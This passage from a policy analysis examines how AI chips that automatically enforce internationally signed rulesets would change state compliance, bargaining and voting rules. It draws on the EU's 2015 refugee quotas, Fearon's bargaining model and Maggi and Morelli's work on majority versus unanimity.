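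If Chayes and Chayes are right, automatic enforcement on AI chips would help governments that lack inspectors, but it would also stop states from making the allowances they normally make for one another. Arguments about ambiguous wording would have to be settled during programming, because someone has to choose one meaning before the rule can run.

If Downs and colleagues are right, automatic enforcement might let states agree on limits they could not otherwise trust each other to keep. A low cap on training would be a deep commitment for any country with leading AI companies. Yet their explanation of lenient trade penalties suggests that political leaders would be wary of a system that left no room for noncompliance.

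### The EU's refugee quotas

In September 2015, at the height of a migration crisis, EU governments agreed to relocate 40,000 asylum seekers from Greece and Italy to other member states on a voluntary basis. On 22 September, their home affairs ministers considered relocating a further 120,000, this time with a binding allocation for each country.

Luxembourg's minister Jean Asselborn, whose country held the presidency, wanted a consensus. Agence Europe reported that when some governments would not join one, he moved to a qualified majority vote, in which enough states with enough of the EU's population can bind the rest. The Los Angeles Times (2015) called such a vote extremely rare. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2015) list the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia as voting against the decision and Finland as abstaining.

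The Czech government predicted that the scheme would never work and argued that such a major decision needed consensus for all EU nations to see it as legitimate. Romania objected to "an automatic system of redistribution". Finland was willing to take about 2,400 people but wanted governments to agree on the numbers separately from the binding decision.

The system was far from automatic. At least once every three months, each government had to indicate how many people it could take soon, but the decision set no quarterly minimum. Greece and Italy then proposed individuals for the receiving government to approve. It could refuse them only on limited grounds, chiefly danger to national security or public order.

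The two schemes originally aimed to relocate 160,000 people. According to the European Court of Auditors (2019), governments never allocated 7,744 of these places and later made 54,000 available for Syrians in Turkey, which left a legal commitment of 98,256. The schemes relocated 34,705 people, including some who went to Norway, Switzerland and Liechtenstein. EU members themselves met about 32 percent of their commitment.

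The table compares selected countries' votes with what they did. The European Commission's *Progress report on the European Agenda on Migration* (2017) gives the commitments, which cover both schemes, and *Relocations from Italy and Greece by 7 March 2018* gives the number of people relocated.

| Country | Vote on 22 September 2015 | Legal commitment | Relocated by March 2018 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
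| Finland | Abstained | 2,078 | 1,981 | 95% |
| Germany | For | 27,536 | 10,282 | 37% |
| France | For | 19,714 | 4,944 | 25% |
| Romania | Against | 4,180 | 728 | 17% |
| Spain | For | 9,323 | 1,358 | 15% |
| Austria | For | 1,953 | 39 | 2% |
| Slovakia | Against | 902 | 16 | 2% |
| Czech Republic | Against | 2,691 | 12 | 0.4% |
| Hungary | Against | 1,294 | 0 | 0% |
| Poland | For | 6,182 | 0 | 0% |

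A country's vote on the EU's 2015 quotas for relocating asylum seekers was a poor guide to what it did afterwards. Romania voted against the quotas but met more of its commitment than Spain, which voted for them. Poland also voted for them, but a new government took office that November. In December Poland offered to take 100 people, and Greece and Italy proposed 109 for relocation, but none of them ever went there.

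Hungary never offered a place. The Czech government offered 50 places, took 12 people, and said in March 2017 that its first offer of 30 had been adequate. That June it abandoned quiet noncompliance and formally suspended its participation, citing worsening security and a malfunctioning system.

Slovakia loudly opposed the European Union's refugee quotas but complied minimally. On the day of the vote, Prime Minister Robert Fico vowed not to apply mandatory quotas while he held office (MPR News, *European Union approves quota system to relocate 120,000 refugees*, 2015). Slovakia and Hungary challenged the decision in court and lost. But Slovakia took in 16 people, which may be why it was not sued.

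The European Commission, which can take governments to court for breaking EU law, sued only Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. In a 2017 statement quoted by Delano, it said it had repeatedly called on states that had relocated nobody, or were not offering places, to do so. It did not sue France or Spain, although together they fell more than 22,000 places short, compared with about 8,300 for the four states that had voted against the quotas combined.

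The auditors blame the low numbers on how few people registered for relocation, so reluctance was not the main reason. About 445,000 people in Greece and 36,000 in Italy were potentially eligible, but Greece registered only 27,460 and Italy only 14,307. Officials did not agree on operating procedures until the summer of 2016 in Greece and the end of that year in Italy. This fits Chayes and Chayes's account of limited capacity and time lags.

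Other findings fit the argument of Downs and colleagues better. Bulgaria would not take Eritreans, and the Czech Republic wanted only people with identity and travel documents, though the decisions gave them no right to set such conditions. Countries cited security or public order for most refusals, often without explaining the problem in the individual case. The auditors also think slow offers discouraged some people from applying, so the receiving countries' reluctance probably made the registration problem worse.

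The legal process lasted longer than the obligation it was meant to enforce. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Commission v. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic* (2020), the Commission sent its first reminders in February 2016 and began formal proceedings in June 2017. The relocation decisions expired that September. The three governments then argued that the case had no purpose because they could no longer remedy the breach.

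The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument and ruled against all three in April 2020. It held that a government could not rely on a general concern about security, but needed specific evidence about the person it was refusing. A government also could not excuse itself because it considered the system ineffective. The ruling could support later claims by other states or private parties, but it did not impose a fine. To seek one, the Commission would have had to show that the governments had failed to comply with the judgment, and then bring another case.

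All the governments that resisted remained in the EU, and its later rules demanded less of them. Under the current scheme, members can choose to take in asylum seekers, pay, or send staff or equipment. Few asylum seekers are now relocated, according to Euronews' *EU to relocate just 1,283 asylum seekers in 2026* (2026). In December 2026, ministers agreed on contributions for 2027 and granted deductions to six countries, including Poland and the Czech Republic, according to The Brussels Times' *EU to finalise migration solidarity pool as six nations seek exemptions* (2026). Poland will not have to take anyone in or pay, Euronews (2026) reported. The earlier refusals may have helped bring about this flexibility, although the politics of migration also changed a great deal in those eleven years.

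### If the quotas had executed themselves

Suppose the ministers had instead approved a computerised registry that carried out the quotas. Every quarter, without waiting for governments to offer places, it would assign registered asylum seekers to countries, issue residence papers valid only in their assigned country, book the flights and transfer the EU's payment of €6,000 per person.

Slovakia's 902 places, spread over two years, would have come to about 113 people a quarter. The first would have arrived before the election due in March 2016, making it obvious that Fico could not keep his promise. He could have let them in and blamed the EU, or ordered the border police to turn them away, but he could not have taken only 16 people over two years, as Slovakia did.

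Poland would have received about 770 people a quarter under a government that had played no part in the vote. To refuse them, that government would have had to obstruct the transfers openly, and much sooner than it defied the real decision. The Commission would not have spent more than a year sending reminders, but the EU might have had a much sharper confrontation in early 2016, in the middle of the migration crisis.

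With the registry, the governments in the majority would also have had to meet their quotas in full. France would have received almost 2,500 people a quarter, whether or not it had housing for them. Some governments that supported the quotas might have voted differently if they had expected the quotas to be fully applied.

The benefit to Greece and Italy would have been smaller than the headline target suggests. The two countries registered 41,767 people, about 7,000 more than the schemes relocated. Even a flawless registry could not have moved people who had not registered, though faster transfers would probably have persuaded more people to register. It also could not have made people stay after they were relocated, and 13 of the 16 people Slovakia took in later left.

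Officials would still have had some discretion in the security checks, because deciding whether a particular person is dangerous takes judgement. A reluctant government could have used those checks to refuse people. AI chips have the same weakness wherever a rule depends on facts that the chips cannot measure.

The registry would also have acted on deadlines that politicians missed. Under the 2015 decision, the 54,000 people in the reserve were to be relocated from 26 September 2016. Ministers didn't adopt the change that let governments count Syrians from Turkey instead until 29 September. The delay made no practical difference because no transfers began on the 26th. A registry programmed to act on that date would have started assigning places under a policy that governments were about to change.

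The reversion point, meaning what happens if the parties agree on nothing further, favoured dissenters in the EU but would favour whoever can gather enough signatures under the chip proposals. The EU's relocation decisions lapsed after two years, so a government that held out long enough no longer had to take anybody. Under the chip proposals, an outvoted state's chips would stop working if it held out until its ruleset expired.

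### The costs of tolerating it

Quiet noncompliance hurts the states that were counting on the decision. The EU schemes relocated only about 4 percent of asylum seekers in Italy and 22 percent of those in Greece during the period. The auditors concluded that this was too few to relieve the pressure on either country's asylum system effectively.

Quiet noncompliance can also hide serious cheating. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of the leading powers' warships. Downs and colleagues cite historians who found that Japan broke it systematically and often in secret, and that the United States missed most of the violations. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. The United States also bent the rules, with two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000. Neither country did this because it lacked the capacity to comply.

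States that can keep secrets have an advantage when governments carry out treaty decisions themselves. The Reagan administration tested missile-defence parts under classified rules that it believed kept the tests within the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Chayes and Chayes doubt that it would have accepted the same arrangement from the Soviet Union. A cap on AI training that relied on each government's good faith would likewise favour states whose data centres, regulators and newspapers are hardest for outsiders to examine. A ruleset enforced by the chips would reduce this advantage because the same cap would apply in open and closed countries.

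Once states expect others to cheat, they have less reason to comply, as the fisheries commissions found. The motorway comparison is also limited, because a driver who goes ten miles an hour too fast rarely endangers the whole traffic system. If one training run above the cap could produce a catastrophically dangerous model, as the early advocates of these chips feared, states might reasonably tolerate no breaches. They could tolerate some breaches if the cap mainly serves to slow competition.

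The rules on oil tankers provide some evidence that states will accept less room for evasion. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where few people could check. Discharges were between three and thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 states began to require tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, which keep it from mixing with oil. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the equipment was expensive and reduced the space for cargo.

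Downs and colleagues attribute much of this success to the penalties. Ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Building the rule into the ship made violations easy to find and costly. A guarantee processor differs because it would apply whatever rules the approvers signed later, whereas shipowners knew what the equipment would do when they installed it.

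An automatic rule might even reduce the domestic political damage from losing a vote. No minister would have to introduce an unpopular bill or send inspectors to a national AI company. The government could say that it had voted against the lower cap and had no power to stop it from taking effect.

The 2015 EU vote on refugee quotas suggests that some governments could take credit for voting against a decision while still treating it as binding. *Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Romania, 'no' to allocating refugee quotas* (2015), published the day after the vote by the Warsaw research centre OSW, noted that resisting "diktats" had become an effective way to win voters in the countries that opposed the quotas. The Czech and Romanian governments nevertheless announced that they would abide by the result, and Romania went on to take in several hundred people.

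Fico could not as easily say that he had no choice, because he had promised that the quotas would not apply in Slovakia at all. A leader who promised only to oppose a measure can use that excuse, but one who promised to prevent it would be admitting failure. A leader who had brought the country into a chip agreement would also have to explain why it had bought chips whose rules other governments could change.

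## Does certain enforcement make bargaining harder?

A government that can weaken a decision after losing the vote has less reason to argue over its terms. If chips carry out every decision in full, governments have to settle their disagreements in the negotiations beforehand, which may then take longer. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) describes a general version of this problem, in which states that care a great deal about the future find agreements easier to keep but also have more reason to hold out for better terms.

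### Holding out, then keeping the deal

In Fearon's model, two states bargain over two possible deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite. Cooperation produces total benefits of 1 a year, and a deal gives the first state a share *z* and the second state the rest. The share *z* equals *x* in the first state's favourite deal and a smaller amount, *y*, in the second state's favourite.

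The states first hold out against each other. Each chooses how long to wait before it gives in, and the one that gives in sooner gets the worse deal. The first state loses *c*₁ and the second loses *c*₂ for each year they wait, because the arms race or trade war continues.

Once they agree, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating in the short run although both do better if neither cheats. A cheat earns *a* a year until the other side notices, which takes a time Δ. After that neither state ever cooperates again. If the states discount the future at a rate *r*, the first state keeps the deal when

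*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*₁) / (*a* − *z*)]

The second state's condition is the same, with *c*₂ in place of *c*₁ and its own share, 1 − *z*, in place of *z*. A deal is therefore easier to enforce when states discount the future less, notice cheating sooner, gain less from it and lose more if cooperation ends. Lopsided deals are harder to enforce because the state with the smaller share has more reason to cheat.

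Suppose cheating earns 20 a year, each state loses 1 a year after a breakdown, and both discount the future at 10% a year. An even split then holds if cheating is detected within about nine months, while a deal that gives one state all the benefits holds only if cheating is detected within about six months.

If both favourites are enforceable and neither state gives in at once, the average wait for an agreement is

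(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

In the example, if each state holds out for all the benefits, the average wait is five years. It rises to ten if they discount the future at only 5%, because the better deal is then worth more over its lifetime and a year's delay matters less. Larger losses from a breakdown shorten the wait. In Fearon's own illustration, each state loses 5 a year from a breakdown, and the average wait is one year. These are the slowest outcomes the model allows, and in others one side may concede immediately.

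The time it takes to notice cheating does not appear in the second formula, so once both deals are enforceable, making them more secure does not prolong the bargaining. Certain enforcement matters earlier, when it determines which deals are worth bargaining over. If the states expect every deal to collapse, they have no reason to bargain seriously, and chips that reliably enforced a deal could give them a reason.

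Better enforcement also makes more lopsided deals possible. If cheating takes seven months to detect, a deal will hold only if it gives each state at least about a fifth of the benefits. Each state holds out for the best such deal, and the average wait for agreement is about two and a half years. If chips blocked cheating, each state could hold out for all the benefits, and the average wait would double to five years. Quiet noncompliance has the opposite effect, because a state that expects to recover part of its losses by complying slowly has less to lose by conceding.

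The weakest part of the model is that it allows only two possible deals. Standard bargaining models predict that states will agree at once when they can propose any compromise and each knows how much delay harms the other. Fearon replies that states rarely know this. Without that knowledge, long standoffs can return, because a state may wait to show that it does not need a deal badly.

How well the model fits AI chips depends on what governments are arguing about. A training cap is easy to compromise on, because negotiators who want 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP can settle on 3 × 10²⁵. They would find it harder to compromise on whether a particular state gets a veto.

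### Arms talks and trade rounds

Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections in the 1950s because it expected the inspectors to spy. Nikita Khrushchev made this point to the American diplomat Averell Harriman, saying that you cannot stop a mouse from going for the cheese. Without inspections, neither side could be sure of catching the other cheating, and the talks were mostly for show.

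Bargaining was an obstacle as well as monitoring. In June 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States bargaining power that it should not give up for small concessions. Dulles was holding out, even though this meant a continuing arms race, because he expected the Soviet Union to weaken first.

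Reconnaissance satellites solved much of the problem of monitoring missiles in the early 1960s. The United States and the Soviet Union could then bargain seriously over the SALT I agreements of 1972, and their hardest arguments were about which missiles to count and how many each side could have. Guarantee processors might have a similar effect on AI talks by removing the fear of cheating and exposing disagreements over terms.

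This history also bears on the claim by Downs and colleagues that weak enforcement keeps treaties shallow. Fearon points out that if leaders were giving up large benefits because enforcement was weak, they should be unhappy about it and looking for remedies. But in the 1950s most American officials thought an arms build-up would make the United States safer than any agreement they could get.

Trade negotiators also spent far more effort on who would make concessions than on how to prevent cheating. In the GATT's Kennedy Round, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the US government's authority to negotiate ran out. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community held out against each other over farm subsidies and let three such deadlines pass. Fearon thinks they bargained so hard because they expected the result to bind them.

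He cautions that these cases are limited evidence. Governments seldom negotiate seriously over deals they consider unenforceable, so a historian who studies negotiations will mostly find cases in which enforcement was not the main worry. The model's key variable, how much a government values the future, is also hard to measure.

### Later tests

The most direct test compares agreements by their planned length. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) found that, in a random sample of international agreements on different subjects, those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. Fearon's model predicts this, but governments choose whether to include an end date and may be more willing to do so when the subject is easy to agree on.

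Bearce, Floros and McKibben (2009), in *The Shadow of the Future and International Bargaining*, studied an earlier step, whether states start bargaining at all. Political scientists use "shadow of the future" to mean how much later dealings matter to a decision today. Bearce and his colleagues assumed that this shadow was longer for states that belonged to many of the same international organisations, had growing economies and did not face an election soon. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, doubts that these measures capture only the shadow of the future. Shared membership, for instance, may simply make talks easier to arrange.

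Tingley avoided the measurement problem by running a laboratory experiment with 72 participants. It tested a different Fearon model, from 1995, of why a declining state might start a war. In each round, one player offered the other a share of a prize. If the other refused, both paid a fifth of the prize's value, and a lottery gave one of them the whole prize for the rest of the game. The responder's chance of winning the lottery fell from 70% in the first round to 30% in every later one.

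Each round had a 30% chance of leading to another for half the participants and a 70% chance for the rest. Once the players had some experience, responders rejected 51% of first offers in the shorter game and 63% in the longer one, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance. The gap was much clearer for generous offers of at least 70% of the prize, with responders rejecting 35% in the shorter game and 61% in the longer one.

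The responders refused good offers because the proposer could not promise to remain generous after growing stronger. They were not holding out for better terms, so the experiment does not confirm the 1998 model. A state that expects to fall behind in AI would have the same worry about a stronger partner under any agreement. A signed ruleset could hold that partner to its promise, but only until the ruleset expired.

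### Three-month rules under long-lasting institutions

The concern about hard bargaining seems much weaker if each update lasts only three months, as in Aarne and Petrie's example. Fearon's model predicts that states will settle faster when a deal lasts for a limited time. At a discount rate of 10%, an extra benefit of 1 a year is worth 10 if it lasts for ever but only about 0.25 if it lasts three months. Few governments would endure a long standoff for a benefit one-fortieth as large.

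Expiry dates are also attractive when nobody knows how a technology will develop. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that states limit how long agreements last more often when they are less certain about the future, to protect themselves in case the terms turn out badly.

But a vote on a three-month ruleset can have effects that last longer than three months. The winners can extend the ruleset, and a state that wants to reverse it must collect enough signatures. A number that has been in force for a year also becomes the obvious starting point for the next negotiation. A government that expects this will fight as hard over a quarterly update as it would over a much longer commitment.

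The most durable terms are outside the quarterly file, including who holds keys, how many must sign and what chips do when their rules expire. Updates could change some of these terms, but only if governments that may benefit from the existing arrangement sign them. The founding negotiations would therefore probably be the hardest. Fearon expects bargaining to be worse when states create an international regime than when they negotiate particular agreements within it, and infers that a regime may be harder to set up if states expect it to be stronger.

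Frequent renewal also brings risks. Rulesets that last three months would need 40 renewals in ten years. If each renewal had a 2% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure over the decade would be 55%.

Governments would also prepare for each renewal. Beccherle and Tirole (2010) show that countries expecting a later climate negotiation try to secure a good bargaining position, which raises emissions in the meantime. A state might similarly stockpile older, unrestricted AI chips so that it would suffer less than others if the next renewal failed.

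Elections would further complicate bargaining. *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith, 2022) models agreements that governments can later renegotiate. In the model, leaders consider who will hold office next when they bargain, and a foreign government can influence an election through what it offers beforehand. If five states each held an election every four years, about one renewal period in three would include one.

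### If nobody signs

When states fail to agree on a new cap under an ordinary treaty, the old cap usually stays in force. If the rules on the chips expire and cannot be extended, the chips lock down instead, so a refusal to sign threatens everyone, including governments that had no part in the dispute.

In Fearon's formula, lockdown raises the costs of waiting, *c*₁ and *c*₂. If both rose from 1 to 50 a year in the earlier example, the average wait would fall from five years to about five weeks. So the prospect of lockdown should make governments settle faster.

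It would also change which state gets its way. In a version of the model where neither state knows the other's costs, the state that loses less from delay holds out longer and wins. In a dispute over lockdown, that is the state least dependent on AI chips. A government with a few small data centres could press demands on one whose banks and hospitals rely on AI all day. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which an approver has secretly found a way around the protections on its own chips. It could refuse to sign any update, disabling everyone else's chips while its own kept working.

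If a smaller group of approvers can extend the current ruleset, the reversion point moves back towards the old rules. This weakens the threat of lockdown, but it also removes the pressure to agree. Negotiators in the Kennedy Round made concessions when they believed the deadline was real, whereas in the Uruguay Round the deadline moved and the standoff continued. Governments will probably rely on extensions if they are easy to get, but will face threats to withhold signatures if they are not.

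Aarne and Petrie suggest a reversion point between lockdown and the old rules. An expired chip could fall back on a baseline ruleset that allowed small computations and perhaps everyday use of approved models. Failure to agree would then halt development of advanced AI without shutting down the services people already use. This might make extensions unnecessary. But a baseline ruleset would be very hard to build into early devices, and major states would probably still refuse to risk losing access to frontier research indefinitely.

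Some people might want the threat to remain. Aarne and Petrie mention the argument that AI development affects all of humanity and should go ahead only with the consent of every major stakeholder. Governments with little AI industry of their own could use a veto to demand a share of the benefits or stricter safety rules.

### Two approvers against one

The number of signatures needed for an extension determines who can make threats. Aarne and Petrie consider a system with three approvers, which could be major states or blocs.

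| Signatures needed to extend | Smallest group that can force a lockdown | Smallest group that can keep the old rules |
|---|---|---|
| One | All three | Any one |
| Two | Any two | Any two |
| Three | Any one | All three |

Requiring two of the three signatures prevents any single approver from forcing a lockdown or keeping the old rules in force, but any two can refuse an extension until the third meets their demands. In the five-state example, where an extension takes three signatures, three states would have to refuse together.

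Suppose a lockdown would make approver A lose 60 a week and B and C lose 20 each. B and C jointly demand 30 from A, to share equally, in return for signing. A might refuse, because B and C would also suffer from a lockdown. Or A might offer B 20 to sign alone, which is more than the 15 B would get under the pact and less than the 30 A would have to pay. C, left with nothing, could then offer its signature for 10. If A switched to C, B would have reason to propose a new pact with C, and the bargaining could start again.

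Gallop (2016), in *More Dangerous Than Dyads*, finds a related problem in a model of war. Two well-informed states that can trust each other's promises always have some settlement that both prefer to fighting. With three states, bargaining can break down even under the same conditions. Certain enforcement would therefore not guarantee that several approvers reach a settlement, even if it removed every doubt about whether they would keep it.

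An advantage of larger groups is that they can sometimes go ahead without a state that holds out. When talks with Britain stalled over the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty on the European Community's internal market, France and Germany raised the prospect of a free-trade area of their own. Fearon treats the risk of exclusion as another disadvantage of delay, which discourages standoffs. The threat of exclusion would work on a state whose signature and factories the others could do without, but not on one that makes essential parts of the chips.

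### Deals around the vote

Most international bodies don't make decisions by formal voting rules alone. In *Informal Governance in the European Union* (2013), the political scientist Mareike Kleine argues that EU governments often avoid outvoting a member that faces strong opposition at home. They keep negotiating after they have enough votes to win, and adjust the measure or how it is applied. The 2015 vote on refugee quotas was a rare case in which governments outvoted such members.

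Powerful states also get around rules that would constrain them. Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) describes a bargain at bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, in which weaker states have a real say in ordinary business and tolerate informal intervention by the leading states when those states' most important interests are at risk. The United States has about a sixth of the Fund's votes, but its informal influence over an urgent loan to an ally can be much greater.

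Giving every state a veto does not make them equal. Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) examines trade talks, where decisions formally require consensus. At the end of the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community left the old GATT and joined the new World Trade Organization, whose members had to accept the whole package of agreements. Developing countries that stayed out would lose their guaranteed access to the two largest markets. The two powers had thus changed the reversion point, which is the situation states are left in if they don't agree. States that design and make AI chips could try something similar by producing a new line of chips that accepted a different set of keys.

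An informal assurance can bring a reluctant state into an agreement. A recent example is Pax Silica, an American initiative to build an alliance for supplying chips, minerals and other materials for AI. The EU joined in late June 2026, after France dropped its objections, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026). France had received informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American export controls on chips. Copying them might have affected sales of ASML's chipmaking machines. The EU also wanted a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and AI models, but did not get one.

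The guarantee to France was about how other governments would apply the arrangement. If the export rules had been part of a ruleset, such a promise would have been worth little unless it was written into the signed file. A promise about access to future chips would be different, because it is about what a government will sell, and no ruleset can make a government sell anything. The table below shows which kinds of deal would still work if a vote on AI chips were self-executing.

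| Deal | After an ordinary decision | After a self-executing vote |
|---|---|---|
| The outvoted state applies the rule late | The others need only be patient | The signed file must contain a later start date |
| It exempts a training run already under way | Its own regulator can allow this | Enough approvers must sign an exception |
| Other states overlook a breach | They can say nothing | The chips block the breach, though states can still overlook hidden older chips |
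| States soften the text before voting | Possible | Possible |
| The majority offers money or a trade concession | Possible | Possible |
| A state promises its vote on a later issue | Possible | Possible, but the chips do not enforce the promise |

Self-execution would therefore push concessions into the text, where more governments could see them and might ask for the same treatment. A leader who wanted to keep a favour secret from voters at home, or from a rival, would find it harder to accept one.

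Side payments would become more important as the other options disappeared, and short update lifetimes could make them more reliable. A government that signed a lower cap in return for ten years of aid could withhold its next signature if the money stopped after one year. This would help only governments whose signatures the others needed, because a state that the majority could outvote every quarter would have to trust the majority to keep paying.

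## How do higher stakes change the choice of voting rule?

A government that loses a self-executing vote bears the full consequences of the decision, whereas under an ordinary treaty it could delay or dilute the result. In an economic model of international voting, states fall back on unanimity when outvoted members would not comply. A system that guaranteed compliance would therefore let them decide by majority, even though each state would have more to lose from being outvoted. But the model assumes that all states are alike, and a powerful state that expects to lose many votes would still have good reason to insist on a veto.

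### Voting when nobody has to obey

In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2006) try to explain why some international organisations decide by unanimity and others by majority. NATO and the World Trade Organization make rules by unanimity, while most United Nations agencies use some form of majority rule. Earlier models generally assumed that members obey the result of a vote. Under that assumption, unanimity seldom makes sense, because one member can block a measure that would help the others much more than it would hurt that member. Maggi and Morelli dropped the assumption. An earlier version of the article, their 2003 working paper, gives the full model.

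Suppose *N* states vote on a series of measures, each of which works only if all of them take part. For example, if one member of a customs union refuses to raise the common tariff, it can undo the effect for everyone. If all take part, each state receives a benefit *B*. Taking part costs a state either θL, which is less than *B*, or θH, which is more, so a state votes in favour if its cost is θL and against if it is θH. No state knows which cost it will face on a future measure, and all have the same chance of facing the high one.

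Suppose an outside authority can make outvoted states take part. A measure is then worth adopting if its supporters gain more in total than its opponents lose. The number of votes it should need is

*N*(θH − *B*) / (θH − θL), rounded up.

The required share of votes depends on how an opponent's loss compares with a supporter's gain. If each opponent loses twice as much as each supporter gains, a measure should need two-thirds of the votes.

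Without such an authority, an outvoted state can save θH − *B* by refusing to take part. In the model, the others respond by never cooperating again, so the state gives up everything it expected to gain from later votes. It complies only if

θH − *B* ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × *U*

Here *U* is a government's average net gain per vote from membership, and δ is the weight it puts on the next vote relative to this one. If δ is 0.8, δ / (1 − δ) is 4, so the government values all its future votes together at four times *U*.

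When the condition fails, states cannot sustain a majority rule, because outvoted members would refuse to take part. Unanimity is then the best rule they can sustain. It needs no enforcement because no state ever has to act against its own interests.

### An example with five states

In a hypothetical example, five states vote on measures with *B* = 1, θL = 0.5 and θH = 1.4, so a supporter gains 0.5 and an opponent loses 0.4. Each state has a 60% chance of favouring any measure, independently of the others. The formula gives 2.2, which rounds up to a quota of three votes.

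| States in favour | Chance | Total net gain if all take part | Contribution to each state's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 7.8% | 2.5 | 0.039 |
| Four | 25.9% | 1.6 | 0.083 |
| Three | 34.6% | 0.7 | 0.048 |
| Two or fewer | 31.7% | Negative | 0, because the measure fails |

Under the three-vote quota, each state gains an average of about 0.170 per vote. Under unanimity it gains only 0.039, because more than nine in ten measures fail, including most of the worthwhile ones.

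An outvoted state can save 0.4 by refusing to comply, so the majority rule works without enforcement only if δ is at least about 0.70. Requiring four votes instead of three would make compliance harder, because an outvoted state would still save 0.4 by refusing, but membership would be worth only 0.122 per vote. δ would then have to be at least about 0.77. Maggi and Morelli therefore find that states should choose either the best majority quota or unanimity, rather than a quota in between.

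Governments may have a low δ because they are impatient or expect to lose office. Suppose votes happen once a year. A government discounts the next year by 5% and has a one in four chance of losing power before then. If it cares only about what happens while it is in office, its δ is about 0.71, just enough for it to comply.

More frequent votes raise δ because the next vote comes sooner. If the same government voted quarterly and each vote mattered as much as the annual one, its δ would be about 0.92. Short update lifetimes might therefore help states obey majority decisions even without automatic enforcement.

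States also find a majority rule easier to sustain when they tend to agree, because agreement makes membership more valuable and so gives an outvoted state more to lose by refusing to comply. In the example, the δ needed for compliance falls from 0.70 towards 0.57 as the five states' preferences become more closely aligned. Like-minded states are also the ones that would lose least by requiring unanimity instead. Rivals with opposed interests in AI would have more trouble sustaining a majority rule on their own, so they have more to gain from a machine that enforces it.

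A self-executing vote removes the compliance condition for any measure that chips can enforce. The five states could then use the three-vote quota whatever their δ. For impatient governments, this would raise the average gain from 0.039 to 0.170. Patient governments would gain nothing extra on ordinary measures because they would have complied anyway.

### What changes when the stakes rise

Suppose the five states face an unusually important measure, so rare that it hardly affects the average value of membership. An outvoted state would lose 2.0 instead of 0.4. Without enforcement, it would comply only if its δ were at least about 0.92. The government in the example above would refuse if votes were annual. It would also refuse if they were quarterly, though its δ would then be only slightly too low.

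When compliance is certain, the best quota depends only on the ratio of an opponent's loss to a supporter's gain, so it stays the same if both double. The table extends the illustration to several kinds of measure, all assumed to be rare except the ordinary one.

| Measure | Supporter's gain | Opponent's loss | Best quota with enforcement | δ needed to comply without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3 of 5 | 0.70 |
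| Everything doubled | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3 of 5 | 0.82 |
| Large loss | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4 of 5 | 0.92 |
| Extreme loss | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5 of 5 | Does not apply |

Only the last measure calls for unanimity when votes are self-executing. With five states, unanimity is needed when one opponent would lose more than the four supporters would gain combined. A lower training cap might meet this condition if it destroyed one country's leading AI companies and made the others only a little safer, but not if it substantially reduced the risk of a catastrophe for all five.

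Without enforcement, states with a δ between 0.70 and 0.92 should decide ordinary measures by majority and the large-loss measure by unanimity. Maggi and Morelli suggest that this helps explain why the European Union decides most questions by simple or qualified majority but requires unanimity for foreign policy, security policy and the admission of new members. In the model, governments that could rely on compliance would not have this reason to treat sensitive issues differently.

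Petrie and Aarne's lower threshold for changing a single number applies regardless of the stakes, so it could cover some of the most contentious decisions, such as a deep cut in the training cap.

Self-execution would make the biggest difference to rare votes with high stakes, because outvoted governments would probably obey many ordinary decisions even without it. Governments would also be most reluctant to give up a veto in these high-stakes votes.

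The choice between majority rule and unanimity is less stark if states can adopt part of a measure. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2020) extends the model to measures whose strength can be adjusted. In that version, states can always do better than unanimity, even when outvoted members would not obey the full measure.

Suppose δ is 0.6 in the five-state example, too low for the majority rule to work. The states could adopt measures in full when all five agree and at about 29% strength when only three or four do. An outvoted state would then lose about 0.11 instead of 0.4, a small enough loss that it would comply. The average gain would be about 0.077, twice the gain under unanimity. States could weaken a training cap this way by agreeing on a figure between the old cap and the one the majority wanted. Enforcement would matter less for rules like these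 than for yes-or-no decisions.

The assumption that every state must take part is another limitation. A cap that four states follow may still reduce the danger from advanced AI, though less than one that all five follow. Maggi and Morelli consider measures that a "coalition of the willing" can carry out, as when EU members adopted the euro without Britain. Their main result still holds if states that stay out get little of the benefit, or if taking part is only a small burden for supporters. A training cap that prevented a catastrophe would protect everyone, so if it was also burdensome to follow, even a state that favoured it might prefer to leave that burden to others.

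Governments may also give less weight to their immediate interests than they do in the model. Macé and Treibich (2024), in *Repeated Majority Voting*, find that committee members who meet repeatedly sometimes vote against their immediate preference to serve the group's long-term interest. A majority might spare a state from a measure that would hurt it badly, expecting similar consideration later. This could still happen with self-executing votes, but a state would have to trust the majority in advance to show restraint, because it could not limit the damage after the vote.

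### Binding and non-binding votes in the laboratory

In *Voting, Punishment, and Public Goods*, Kroll, Cherry and Shogren (2007) tested how much enforcement matters when a group votes. They divided 140 students at St. Lawrence University into groups of five. In each round, every student received ten tokens to keep or put into a common fund. For each token in the fund, each of the five members earned 0.4 tokens.

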